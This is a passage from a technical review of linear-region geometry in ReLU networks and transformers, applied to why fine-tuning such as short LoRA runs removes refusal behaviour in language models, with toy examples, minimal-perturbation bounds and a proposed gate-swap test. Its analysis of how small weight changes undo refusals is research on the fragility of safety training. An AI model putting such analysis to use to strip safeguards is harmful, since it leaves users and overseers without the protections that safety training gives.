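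They tested this on 1,000 random points with random labels, training for 100 epochs. In wider networks, a smaller share of the gates flipped and the weights stayed closer to their initial values. *Learning Overparameterized Neural Networks via Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Data* (2018) gives an earlier proof that relies on the same effect. The proof replaces the true gradient with a "pseudo gradient" computed with all gates held fixed, and the two stay close for long enough to train the network.

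Researchers call this regime lazy training. The network's output is then close to a linear function of its weight changes:

f(θ + Δθ; x) ≈ f(θ; x) + ∇f(θ; x)·Δθ.

Training in this regime is equivalent to a simpler method that uses the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to weight changes. The proof by Du and colleagues requires the network's width to grow with the sixth power of the number of training examples, and no practical network is that wide. But starting from pretrained weights might have a similar effect to large width, because the model already performs well and needs to change less.

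The evidence that the linear approximation holds for language models is mixed. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites empirical support for it in pretrained language models, and *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes its own check on LLaMA-3-8B. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that earlier experiments found ordinary fine-tuning to be close to linear in some cases and not in others. They made it more linear by adding a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖², for moving away from the original weights θ_0. Their bound on the distance from θ_0 keeps growing with training time without the penalty, but levels off with it. Too strong a penalty can make the model worse at the new task.

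If a fine-tuning run that removes refusal is close to linear, gate flips cannot be contributing much to the loss. But a run can be nonlinear without any flips, because changes in different layers multiply each other.

### What trained networks store in their gates

Experiments on networks trained from scratch appear to point the other way. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, divide a ReLU network into paths, each of which runs from one input through one unit per layer to the output. A path contributes the product of its input, its weights and its gates, so it contributes nothing if any gate along it is off. The network's output is the sum over all paths:

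f(x) = Σ_p φ_p(x) v_p.

The neural path feature φ_p(x) is the input multiplied by the gates on path p, and the neural path value v_p is the product of the weights on that path. For the toy input (1, 0.6), the two paths through h1 contribute 2 and 1.2, and the two through h2 contribute −1 and 0.6. The constants contribute −2 and −0.5, for a total of 0.3.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh tested how much of a network's learning is in its gates. They built networks in which one part supplies the gates and another supplies the values, much like the decoupled networks of Sotoudeh and Thakur. They trained an ordinary ReLU network, kept its gates, discarded its weights and trained new values from a random start. For comparison, they did the same with the gates of an untrained network. The table gives the accuracy on test images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The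 last column shows how much of the accuracy gap between random gates and the full network is closed by using learned gates.

| Network and optimizer | Random gates | Learned gates, new values | Ordinary ReLU network | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 95.9% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 63% |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 96.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 58.9% | 63.1% | 67.0% | 51% |
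| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | 64.9% | 71.4% | 72.4% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with global pooling, SGD | 67.4% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with global pooling, Adam | 67.1% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 95% |

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is in its gates. This fits the networks with global pooling well and the others less well. It also needs a qualification, because the gates were good features for the task but did not contain the answers by themselves. The new values were learned from the full labelled training set. Even with random gates, new values reached 67% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 10%.

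The gates improve steadily during training. Accuracy was 72% with gates taken from the pooling network after 10 epochs and 79.4% with gates taken after 60. The kernel method that corresponds to an infinitely wide, perfectly lazy version of the network reached 77.4%. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021), in *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality*, therefore attribute the advantage of ordinary networks over lazy ones to learning in the gates.

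These findings are compatible with a second-order gate term because training from scratch changes the weights a lot. By the end, many pre-activations have little relation to their random initial values. In the last row of the earlier table, which shows the extreme case, half of all gates flip and the gate term is 71% as large as the map term. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights much less, so it could weaken refusal mainly through the maps even if refusal originally depended on gates that safety training had shaped.

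Training also explains how gates can change so much without being targeted directly. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Deep Gated Networks*, split the gradient into one part that adjusts the strengths of paths and another that adjusts the gates. The derivative of a hard ReLU gate is zero wherever it is defined, so the second part vanishes, and each training step uses a gradient computed with the current gates held fixed. Gates still flip as a by-product of the weight change, and the next gradient is computed with the new gates. Over thousands of steps, this can produce an entirely different set of gates, even though the flips in any single step have little immediate effect on the output.

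### The smallest change that switches a decision

A different way to compare the two effects is to ask how far the weights have to move before the behaviour changes. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derived a formula for changes to a single layer. Let a be the vector that enters the layer, and let q be the change in the layer's pre-activations that would produce the desired new output. For one input, the smallest change to the weight matrix is

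ΔW = q aᵀ / ‖a‖², with size ‖q‖ / ‖a‖.

A small weight change can therefore switch a decision if the shift q that later layers require is small, or if the incoming vector is long. For several inputs at once, the formula uses a generalized inverse of the matrix of incoming vectors. The rank of the resulting ΔW is at most the number of inputs whose outputs change. Switching the decision on a single request takes only a rank-one change to one matrix, which LoRA can easily express.

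The formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, meaning that nearby outputs correspond to unique nearby inputs. ReLU layers generally violate this, because a unit that is off outputs zero whatever its exact input. According to Evans and Tanner, one can still choose a suitable q in that case, but the result is only an upper limit on the smallest change.

If the constants count as weights, the smallest change to the toy network's first layer that brings the score to zero at (1, 0.6) has a size of 0.087. It lowers the pre-activation of h1 from 0.6 to 0.48 and raises that of h2 from 0.4 to 0.46, so both gates stay on. The smallest first-layer change that flips either gate at this input has a size of 0.26, three times as large. Any first-layer change smaller than 0.26 that removes the refusal therefore does so by changing the linear map, without flipping a gate.

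Evans and Tanner also give a lower limit on the size of a weight change that switches a model's decision, which holds for any architecture and for changes to several layers at once. If γ is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and K is the maximum rate at which the scores can change with the weights, the change must have a size of at least γ / (√2 K). Using the refusal margin of Guo and colleagues as γ gives a minimum size for a weight change that makes compliance more likely than refusal at the first token. The limit applies equally to changes in maps and in gates, so we can use it to estimate how fragile a refusal is, but not to identify which mechanism breaks it.

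### The gate-swap test

Researchers could use decoupled networks to test directly whether gate flips cause a loss of refusal. They would record the gates of an aligned model and a fine-tuned version of it on a request that the fine-tuned version complies with, then run each model's weights with the other model's gates. In both hybrids, each unit would multiply its own pre-activation by the recorded gate.

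The table applies this to four of the changes to the toy network. A positive score means refusal.

| Change and input | Old network | New network | New weights, old gates | Old weights, new gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight of h1 from 2 to 1.4, at (1, 0.6) | 0.3 | −0.06 | −0.06 | 0.3 |
| Constant in h1 from −1 to −1.7, at (1, 0.6) | 0.3 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Constant in h2 from 0 to −0.5, at (1, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
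| Constant in h2 from 0 to 1.2, at (0.6, 1) | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

After the output weight changes, the network still complies with the old gates, and the original network still refuses with the new gates, so the change in the maps caused the loss of refusal. When the constant in h1 falls to −1.7, the new weights alone or the new gates alone are enough to produce compliance. Running only the second hybrid would suggest that the gate flip caused the loss, but the network had stopped refusing long before the gate flipped. In the last row, both hybrids refuse, so the loss requires both the new weights and the new gates.

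In the remaining case, the old gates restore refusal and the new gates alone remove it. In a network with one hidden layer whose output weights keep their signs, this can happen only if several gates flip and some of their units raise the score while others lower it. A clean result of this kind would be the strongest evidence for the partition account.

The two hybrids can also divide the same change very differently. When the constant in h2 falls to −0.5, the score rises by 0.4. The gate term is −0.1 when measured against the old gates, but it is the entire +0.4 when measured against the new gates, because the map term is then zero. The discrepancy is small when the weight change is small, but for a large change the results are informative only if both hybrids agree.

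In a transformer, the experimenter also has to decide where the replacement gates come from. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a similar choice for attention heads. The researchers moved a head from a late training checkpoint of a language model into an early one in two ways. The first method inserted the output that the late head had produced on the same prompt. The second copied the head's weights and let it compute a new output from the early model's activations. Only the second method tests whether what the head has learned works inside the early model.

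Gates can be replaced in the same two ways. Using gates recorded from the aligned model undoes every flip, whatever its cause. Using the aligned model's key vectors to compute fresh gates from the fine-tuned model's residual stream undoes only the flips caused by changed keys, and leaves those caused by changes in earlier layers. In the attention-only runs of Cao and colleagues, the keys never changed, so fresh gates would make no difference, but recorded gates still could. Either version needs a control that flips equally many gates at random, because a hybrid that stops answering harmful requests may just have stopped working. Testing harmless requests is a further check, since a hybrid with restored refusals should still answer them normally.

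## How linear regions move during training

Training moves region boundaries, and in some networks it eventually moves them away from the training data and towards the decision boundary. This is called region migration, and it matters for fragility because a small change can flip a unit's gate only if the unit's pre-activation is already close to zero. Researchers disagree about how general migration is and whether it makes networks more robust. No published study appears to have measured it while a language model gains or loses its refusal behaviour.

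### Counting boundaries near a data point

Local complexity is the density of region boundaries near given data points. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate it as follows:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to each other. Place two points along each direction, at a distance r on either side of the data point. These 2P points are the corners of a cross-shaped frame.
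2. Compute the pre-activation of every first-layer unit at every corner. Count the units that are positive at some corners and negative at others, since their boundaries cut through the frame.
3. Pass the corners through the layer and repeat the count in the next one.
4. Add up the counts from all layers and average over many data points.

They usually set P to 25 and r to 0.005. For the toy input (1, 0.6), a frame along the two axes with r = 0.3 gives a count of 0, because both units stay positive at all four corners. With r = 0.5, the pre-activation of h2 ranges from −0.1 to 0.9, so the count is 1. The count also depends on the frame's orientation. Turning the r = 0.3 frame by 45 degrees raises the count to 1, because one corner moves to about (0.79, 0.81), just across the boundary of h2.

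The estimate detects only boundaries very close to the data. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, and a random frame spans 25. A first-layer boundary typically cuts such a frame only if it lies within about 0.08r of the image, which is 0.0004 for r = 0.005.

The estimate can also be wrong in deeper layers because earlier layers bend the frame. The straight-edged shape between the corners then no longer matches the neighbourhood it stands for, so a boundary can cross one but miss the other. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, this distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for large frames, but stayed low for r up to 0.014. Humayun and colleagues also compared the estimate with exact region counts from SplineCam at 20 points during the training of a three-layer MNIST network. The estimate and the exact counts followed the same trend, so the estimate is probably more reliable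 for changes over time than for absolute numbers.

### Three phases of training

Local complexity typically falls shortly after training begins, rises until the network fits its training data, and then falls again. This second descent is called region migration. The first descent does not occur in some networks, including those that start with unusually large weights.

Humayun and colleagues connect the second descent to two late improvements. One is grokking, in which a network starts to generalize to new data long after it has fitted its training data. The other is delayed robustness, in which a network that already generalizes becomes resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. The researchers generated these examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the network's loss.

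| Network | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Four-layer ReLU network, 200 units per layer | 1,000 MNIST images | The second descent and the rise in robustness both began after about 10,000 of 100,000 steps |
| ResNet18 without batch normalization | CIFAR-10 | Robustness began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy by 200,000 |
| Transformer with GELU, a smooth activation | Modular addition | Local complexity in the MLP layers fell during grokking |
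| GPT-style transformer, 12 layers and 12 heads | Predicting the next character of Shakespeare | The second descent began before test accuracy peaked and continued as robustness rose |

On a two-dimensional slice through three training points, the Shakespeare model's local complexity was high near those points after 197 steps. After 372,759 steps, it was concentrated away from them, especially in the deeper layers.

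In the MNIST network, local complexity fell around random points as well as around training and test images. Exact SplineCam pictures showed the region boundaries gathering around the decision boundary. In an MNIST network that started with weights eight times the usual size, two slices near the decision boundary contained about 88,000 and 123,000 regions after 95,381 steps. Two equally large slices farther from the decision boundary contained about 32,000 and 33,000.

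A classifier needs to change its output sharply at the decision boundary and hardly at all elsewhere, so it makes sense for the bends to collect there. Humayun and colleagues could not explain why this happens so late in training. The bends collected there earlier in wider and deeper networks and with more training data, and later when the networks had to memorize more random labels.

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, also found a long second phase in a small transformer. It fitted a modular division task after about 5,000 steps but generalized only after about 100,000. They tracked how much information the hidden layers kept about the input, not local complexity, so their result supports a late phase of simplification but not region migration specifically.

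### What the mathematics explains

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define local complexity in a way that allows proofs. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to the constant in every unit, which shifts the boundaries slightly. Local complexity is then the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume around an input, averaged over the data. With two inputs, this is the length of boundary lines per unit of area. They prove that it is approximately

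LC ≈ Σ_i E[ ‖∇z_i(x)‖ · ρ(z_i(x)) ],

where z_i is the pre-activation of unit i, ∇z_i is its gradient with respect to the input, and ρ is the normal density with standard deviation σ. The sum includes only units that can affect the output at x. A unit contributes most if its pre-activation is close to zero. For the toy input (1, 0.6) and σ = 0.2, h1 contributes 0.03 and h2 contributes 0.38, since h2 has the nearer boundary.

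This measure can change without any boundary moving. Halving the weights of h2 leaves its boundary at x1 = x2, so the count from the cross-shaped frame stays the same. But the same noise now shifts the boundary twice as far, so the contribution of h2 rises from 0.38 to 0.86. The two versions of local complexity can therefore give different results when training changes the size of the weights.

Patel and Montúfar prove two main links between local complexity and other properties of a network. One concerns the rank of its features, which is the number of independent directions in which a layer's pre-activations can change when the input changes slightly. If R_l is the average rank at layer l, d is the number of inputs and G is the largest gradient of any unit, then

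LC ≤ d · G / (√(2π) σ) · Σ_l √R_l.

A network whose features vary in only a few directions has low local complexity, provided that its gradients are not too large. The number of these directions, ignoring those in which the features barely vary, also gives a lower bound on local complexity, up to correction terms.

The second link is between local complexity (LC) and total variation, the average size of the output's gradient over the data. Apart from correction terms, total variation is at most a constant times K · LC, where K is the most that the remaining layers can amplify a change in any layer. Low local complexity therefore makes the output flat around the data unless K also grows. Patel and Montúfar observed that the relationship can be more complicated during training because K changes too. Their proof that low total variation rules out adversarial examples covers only networks with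 a single input.

The late drop in local complexity has only a heuristic explanation. The researchers replicated the drop on 1,000 MNIST images and suggest that training first stays close to the lazy regime, then moves towards solutions with small weights, which have lower local complexity. But the theory they borrow requires smooth networks, and ReLU networks are not smooth. They also prove an upper bound on local complexity at the global optimum of a related optimization problem, but training may never reach that optimum.

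### Batch normalization keeps boundaries near the data

Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's pre-activation using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of training examples. The network then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, prove that this ties each boundary to the data. Ignoring a small stabilizing constant, the distance from the centre of the batch to a ReLU unit's boundary is

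|β/γ| · (standard deviation of the batch in the direction of the unit's weights).

Batch normalization's shift parameter β starts at 0, so every boundary in the layer initially passes through the centre of the batch. Each unit's own bias has no effect because subtracting the mean cancels it. Without batch normalization, the bias can put the boundary anywhere, including far from all the data.

Qi and colleagues trained networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of 128 units on three small datasets. After 100 epochs, a square around each dataset contained 5,830 to 6,784 regions with batch normalization and 2,238 to 3,968 without it. At least 95% of the difference came from boundaries crossing each other inside the square rather than from more boundaries entering it. A proof establishes where the boundaries lie, but the claim that training with batch normalization produces more regions on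 average is still a hypothesis supported by experiments.

Batch normalization also interfered with migration in larger networks. When Humayun and colleagues added it to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, local complexity was higher, its late descent was weaker, and delayed robustness did not appear. In a ResNet18 with batch normalization trained on the full ImageNet, local complexity rose throughout training.

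A network can perform well with many boundaries near the data, and extra boundaries can even help. Wei, Qi and Shen (2026), in *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, penalize large pre-activations early in training to bring boundaries closer to the data. This improved early accuracy on ImageNet, and final accuracy was similar or slightly better.

### Disputed evidence for migration and robustness

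van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, reproduced the late drop in local complexity on MNIST but attribute it to faulty training. They trained with the optimizer Adam, which takes larger steps relative to the gradient when recent gradients have been small. Very long training makes the gradients tiny, so the steps can become too large and the loss becomes unstable. A second problem arises with cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers. The output scores grow until rounding errors corrupt the gradient, and PGD then has nothing useful to follow. A network can appear robust simply because the attack has stopped working.

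They repeated the MNIST experiments with each problem corrected. With squared-error loss and ordinary Adam, local complexity around the training images began to fall when the loss became unstable, and many units then died, outputting zero for every training image. With AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that limits the step size, local complexity rose smoothly and levelled off, and delayed robustness did not appear. With cross-entropy loss, using 64-bit instead of 32-bit precision kept local complexity stable and prevented delayed robustness.

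These results cast doubt on migration as well as robustness, because the drop in local complexity disappeared when training was stable. Dying units cannot fully explain the drop, which came before the sharp increases in dead units in the cross-entropy run. Van den Beemt and colleagues also trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 for a million steps. These networks became robust to PGD, but had almost no accuracy under stronger attacks. Some MNIST networks kept a little robustness under stronger attacks, and that robustness may be genuine.

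Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. Using AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is stronger than PGD alone, they found that robustness rose as local complexity fell in several image networks and language models. This finding and that of van den Beemt and colleagues can both hold, because a network can resist small input changes and fail completely against larger ones. For ResNet18, Fahradyan and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.0025 per input value, while van den Beemt and colleagues allowed 0.06, 24 times as much. But Fahradyan and colleagues trained their own networks with Adam, so their results do not rule out that unstable training caused the migration.

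One proposed explanation for migration is massive activations, a few entries in a network's internal vectors that are far larger than the rest. A very large entry can make a unit's pre-activation large, which puts the vector far from the unit's boundary. The proof covers ReLU networks with residual connections but without attention or normalization. It also assumes that the same entry dominates in every layer and that every unit gives it substantial weight.

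They tested this cause by setting the largest activations in trained models to zero and comparing the effect with zeroing the same number of random activations. Pythia is a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining.

| Model | Local complexity, unchanged | Largest activations zeroed | Random activations zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image transformer | 47.6 | 62.0 | 47.2 |
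| GPT trained on Shakespeare | 11.7 | 43.1 | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | 2,483 | 3,256 | 2,518 |

Massive activations clearly affect local complexity, but their effect on robustness is harder to isolate because removing them also damages the model. In Pythia 160M, removing them cut next-token prediction accuracy from 41% to 21%. Even the unchanged model kept only 6.6% of its predictions under attack.

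The Pythia results are the closest evidence for language models of practical size. In Pythia 1.4B, local complexity fell during pretraining as massive activations grew and robustness to small changes in the token vectors improved. Pythia's layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector separately, did not prevent the drop. Migration also began relatively earlier than in the small networks, which Fahradyan and colleagues attribute to the much larger training set.

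### What migration would mean for refusals

If safety training caused region migration, boundaries would move away from clearly harmful requests and towards the border between refusal and compliance. Fewer pre-activations would then be close to zero on clearly harmful requests, so a small weight change would flip fewer gates. The gate term from the previous section, already small, would shrink further. On borderline requests, more pre-activations would be close to zero, and gate flips could matter more. The partition account would therefore fit the loss of borderline refusals better than the loss of obvious ones, such as the refusal to explain how to rob a bank.

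Low local complexity does not guarantee that gates resist weight changes. If a unit has no bias term, making its input vector ten times longer puts the boundary ten times further away, but the same weight change still flips the gate because its effect grows by the same factor. Migration caused by massive activations could therefore make a model more robust to changed inputs without making it more robust to fine-tuning.

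Studies of long pretraining also give little reason to expect such protection. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that language models become more sensitive to random weight noise and fine-tuning as pretraining gets longer. Its theoretical analysis uses a two-layer linear network, which has no gates, so this kind of sensitivity does not depend on region boundaries. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) measures how much small disturbances during fine-tuning change the resulting model. Longer pretraining made small image networks more stable but could make language models less stable. Neither study measured refusals or local complexity.

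In the small MNIST network, linear regions began to migrate after about 10,000 steps, whereas Cao and colleagues removed refusals with 200 LoRA steps. Steps are not directly comparable across models and learning rates, but a 200-step run is unlikely to repeat the whole sequence of descent, ascent and second descent. Fine-tuning could still undo earlier migration quickly, just as zeroing a few activations immediately raised local complexity.

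Researchers could test this by tracking local complexity around harmful, borderline and harmless requests, first during safety training and then during fine-tuning. They could compare the Alpaca and school mathematics runs by Cao and colleagues, since only the Alpaca run weakened refusal. If returning boundaries cause that weakening, local complexity around harmful requests should rise in the Alpaca run before the model starts to comply, and rise much less in the mathematics run. The frame used to measure local complexity would have to start at the token vectors, because these runs left the MLP boundaries fixed in the space of each layer's inputs.

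## How far the picture fits transformers

Most current language models have no linear regions in the strict sense. The results so far assume ReLU gates and mostly leave out attention. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues surveyed the MLP activations of 18 models, including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that all were smooth. They also proved that a transformer with such activations is a real-analytic function of its token vectors, which means that a power series gives its exact output near every point. If such a function is affine on even a tiny open set, it is affine everywhere. A language model is not affine everywhere, so it is not affine on any open set of inputs.

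The theorem does not cover every model in the survey. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many MLPs. The router switches abruptly between MLPs, so these models do have sharp boundaries, but the function on either side of a boundary is not affine.

### The parts of a transformer block

A typical block updates a token's residual stream vector h in two steps:

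h' = h + Attention(N(h))

h'' = h' + MLP(N(h'))

N is a normalization step, usually RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned scale.

| Part | Piecewise affine? |
|---|---|
| Residual addition | Yes |
| Matrices that produce queries, keys and values | Yes |
| RMSNorm | No |
| Softmax attention | No, unless the prompt has only one token |
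| MLP with ReLU | Yes |
| MLP with GELU or SiLU | No, but close if pre-activations are large |
| MLP with SwiGLU | No, even with a hard gate |
| Final matrix that scores the vocabulary | Yes |

### Smooth gates

The two most common smooth activations are SiLU(z) = z σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and GELU(z) = z Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. The slope of SiLU rises gradually, from 0.07 at z = −1 to 0.5 at 0 and 0.93 at 1. The slope of GELU rises faster, from −0.08 at −1 to 1.08 at 1. The point where a pre-activation changes sign is therefore the middle of a gradual change in slope rather than a jump.

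SiLU differs from ReLU by at most 0.28, and GELU by at most 0.17. This difference matters less when the pre-activations are large. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in the toy network lowers its score at (1, 0.6) from 0.3 to 0.04, so the network barely refuses. Making the hidden weights and constants ten times larger and the output weights ten times smaller leaves the ReLU score at 0.3 and raises the SiLU score to 0.304.

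Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, measured where pre-activations fall in small language models. In one with 30 million parameters, only 5% of the gate pre-activations exceeded 0.88, but these produced 51% of the gates' total squared output. The most active units were in the nearly linear range, while most others were on the bend or below it. Training models with a gate that returns to zero for large pre-activations, and so has no linear range on the positive side, changed the loss by only about 0.1%. But suppressing the positive side of the SiLU gate in the finished model raised its loss, originally 3.55, by 0.12 to 0.96, depending on the method. A model can apparently adapt to various gate shapes during training, but afterwards it depends on the shape it was trained with. Replacing SiLU with ReLU in a finished model could therefore change the behaviour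 that researchers want to explain.

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, keep the regions but make membership a matter of degree. ReLU outputs the larger of z and 0. If a unit instead outputs z with probability e^z / (e^z + e^0) = σ(z), and 0 otherwise, its average output is z σ(z), which is SiLU. For the toy input (1, 0.6), the two units are on with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.60, so the input belongs 39% to the right wedge, 26% to the top, 21% to the bottom and 14% to the left. Unlike an activation pattern, these percentages reflect how close the input is to each boundary. But every input now belongs to every region to some degree, so counting regions no longer makes sense.

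Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose replacing each smooth activation with a small ReLU network that closely approximates it on a given dataset. This gives the modified model exact linear regions that the original model lacks. Cutting the approximation error a hundredfold takes about ten times as many linear pieces, so the number of regions depends on the chosen accuracy.

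The main result about small weight changes does not require hard gates. If the pre-activation of a SiLU unit shifts by Δz, its output changes by the current slope times Δz, plus a remainder of at most Δz²/4. The slope part corresponds to the map term, and the remainder corresponds to the gate term, which is still second order. Many SiLU units near zero each contribute a little to the remainder, whereas in a ReLU layer all of it comes from the few units that flip.

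### SwiGLU layers

The LLaMA and Qwen model families use SwiGLU, in which each hidden unit has two key vectors, g_i and u_i:

y = Σ SiLU(g_i·x) (u_i·x) v_i.

Replacing SiLU with ReLU would not make this layer piecewise affine. A unit would output zero when g·x is negative, but when g·x is positive its output would be proportional to (g·x)(u·x), which is quadratic in x. For example, if g = (1, 1) and u = (1, −1), the product is (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2². Its gradient is (2, −1.2) at (1, 0.6) and (4, −2.4) at (2, 1.2), even though the gate is on at both points, so the activation pattern no longer determines the slope.

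The second factor can also reverse a unit's effect. When u·x turns negative while the gate stays on, the unit subtracts its value vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. A record of gate states would not show this reversal, so a gate-swap test on a SwiGLU model would have to track both factors.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to build a nearly exact linear map for a single prompt by treating input-dependent factors as constants. In the example, the gate value at (1, 0.6) is 1.6, and treating it as a constant gives 1.6(x1 − x2). This map has the correct output of 0.64, but its gradient is (1.6, −1.6) instead of (2, −1.2). Such a map therefore reproduces the model's output for a prompt, but not how that output would respond to a change in the input.

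### Normalization and cones

SwiGLU layers often have no bias terms, as in *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026). Every gate boundary g·x = 0 then passes through the origin. Multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change its activation pattern, so the regions are cones with their tips at the origin. Ten lines through the origin divide the plane into 20 regions, compared with 56 for ten lines in general position.

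RMSNorm is not piecewise affine, because it gives the same output for x and 2x, but it does not bend the gate boundaries. It divides the vector by a positive number, which cannot change the sign of g·x, and its learned scales only tilt the boundary. The gate boundaries are therefore exactly flat in the residual stream where the MLP reads it, and only the stream's direction determines which gates are on.

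If a gate has a constant c, its boundary behind RMSNorm is g·x = −c · rms(x), where rms(x) is the root mean square of x. This surface is still a cone, but generally a curved one. Boundaries also curve when traced back through an earlier block, because the block adds a function of the normalized vector to the unnormalized one. Ma and Wolfinger state that RMSNorm preserves the assignment of vectors to regions, which is correct for a single layer whose gates have no constants, but not for a whole model.

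### Attention and the tropical limit

An attention head computes a query q from one token's vector and a key k_j and a value v_j from each token it can attend to. These are separate from the key and value vectors of MLP units. The head's output is

A(q) = Σ p_j v_j, where p_j = e^(q·k_j/τ) / Σ_l e^(q·k_l/τ).

The temperature τ determines how strongly the head concentrates on the best-matching key. In standard models, τ is the square root of the number of entries in a key.

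Because the keys and values come from other tokens, the map the model applies to one token depends on the rest of the prompt. The same final word can therefore activate different MLP gates in two requests. A prompt with a single token is an exception, since its only attention weight is always 1. Ma and Wolfinger prove that a transformer with ReLU MLPs and no normalization is exactly piecewise affine in this case.

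For longer prompts, the simplest approach is to analyse each MLP separately, as a function of the residual stream vector. Everything proved about a single ReLU layer then still holds for ReLU MLPs. But this leaves out how the prompt produced that vector and what later layers do with the MLP's output.

*Geometric Capacity of Transformers* takes the temperature to zero instead. This is called the tropical limit, after a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum replaces addition. The head then attends only to the key with the highest score q·k_j and outputs that key's value unchanged. For fixed keys, the space of queries divides into convex cells, one for each key that can score highest, with flat boundaries where two keys tie. A key that is an average of other keys, for example, can at best tie for the highest score, so it has no cell.

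The cells form a power diagram, which assigns each point to the nearest site after subtracting a weight from the squared distance. Here the sites are the keys and the weights are their squared lengths. The rule works because

‖q − k_j‖² − ‖k_j‖² = ‖q‖² − 2 q·k_j,

which is smallest for the key with the highest score.

In this example, a head has the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values 1 and −1, and positive outputs favour refusal. The boundary is the line q1 = q2, and the output is tanh((q1 − q2)/(2τ)). The last column shows how fast the output changes with q1 − q2 at the boundary.

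| Temperature τ | Weight on first key at (1, 0.6) | Output at (1, 0.6) | Output at (1, 0.9) | Slope at boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.46 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.999 | 0.76 | 10 |
| Limit of 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | Jump from −1 to 1 |

The same key gets the largest attention weight at every temperature, so the boundary never moves. Crossing it has little visible effect at τ = 1, but at low temperatures the output changes steeply near the boundary and is almost constant on either side.

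A real head is close to this limit when one key scores far above the others. Let δ be the gap in q·k between the highest-scoring key and the runner-up, N the number of keys, and D the largest distance between the top key's value and any other value. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* proves that the output is then within D(N − 1)e^(−δ/τ) of the top key's value. With 1,000 keys, a gap of 10τ limits the error to about 5% of D. A gap of 5τ gives a bound of 6.7D, which is useless because the error can never exceed D. The tropical limit therefore describes heads well when they concentrate on one token but poorly when they spread their attention.

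Hard attention also differs from a ReLU gate in that a head's output jumps when it switches from one value to another, while a ReLU unit's output stays continuous when its gate flips. If a weight change of size ε carries a share of heads proportional to ε across a tie, and each head's output jumps by a fixed amount, the total effect is proportional to ε, as the map term is. So moving boundaries could matter more for fragility in sharply focused attention heads than in MLPs. The attention-only LoRA runs of Cao and colleagues would be a natural place to look for this effect.

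The paper's main theorem concerns the number of regions in an idealized transformer with hard attention, ReLU MLPs and no normalization. One token's vector varies while the keys from the context stay fixed. For L layers with H heads each and a residual stream of d dimensions, the largest possible number of regions grows with the text length N like

N^(HL) if H < d, and N^((d−1)L) otherwise.

With two layers of eight heads, doubling the length of a long text can multiply the maximum number of regions by about 2^16, or 65,536. As with ReLU networks, reaching this growth rate requires specially constructed weights, and the theorem does not describe trained models. When the whole prompt varies, the keys change along with the queries, so the boundaries are generally quadratic rather than flat. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (2026) constructs transformers that approximate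 piecewise-linear functions, and the number of regions they can attain also grows exponentially with depth.

### Regions for output tokens

One partition is exact in every ordinary language model, whatever its activation functions. The last matrix gives token j the score W_j·h + b_j, and the vectors h for which token j scores highest form a convex cell with flat sides. Ma and Wolfinger describe these cells as a Laguerre diagram, also called a power diagram. Its sites are W_j/2 and its weights are b_j + ‖W_j‖²/4. They define a concept as one cell and a category as a union of cells.

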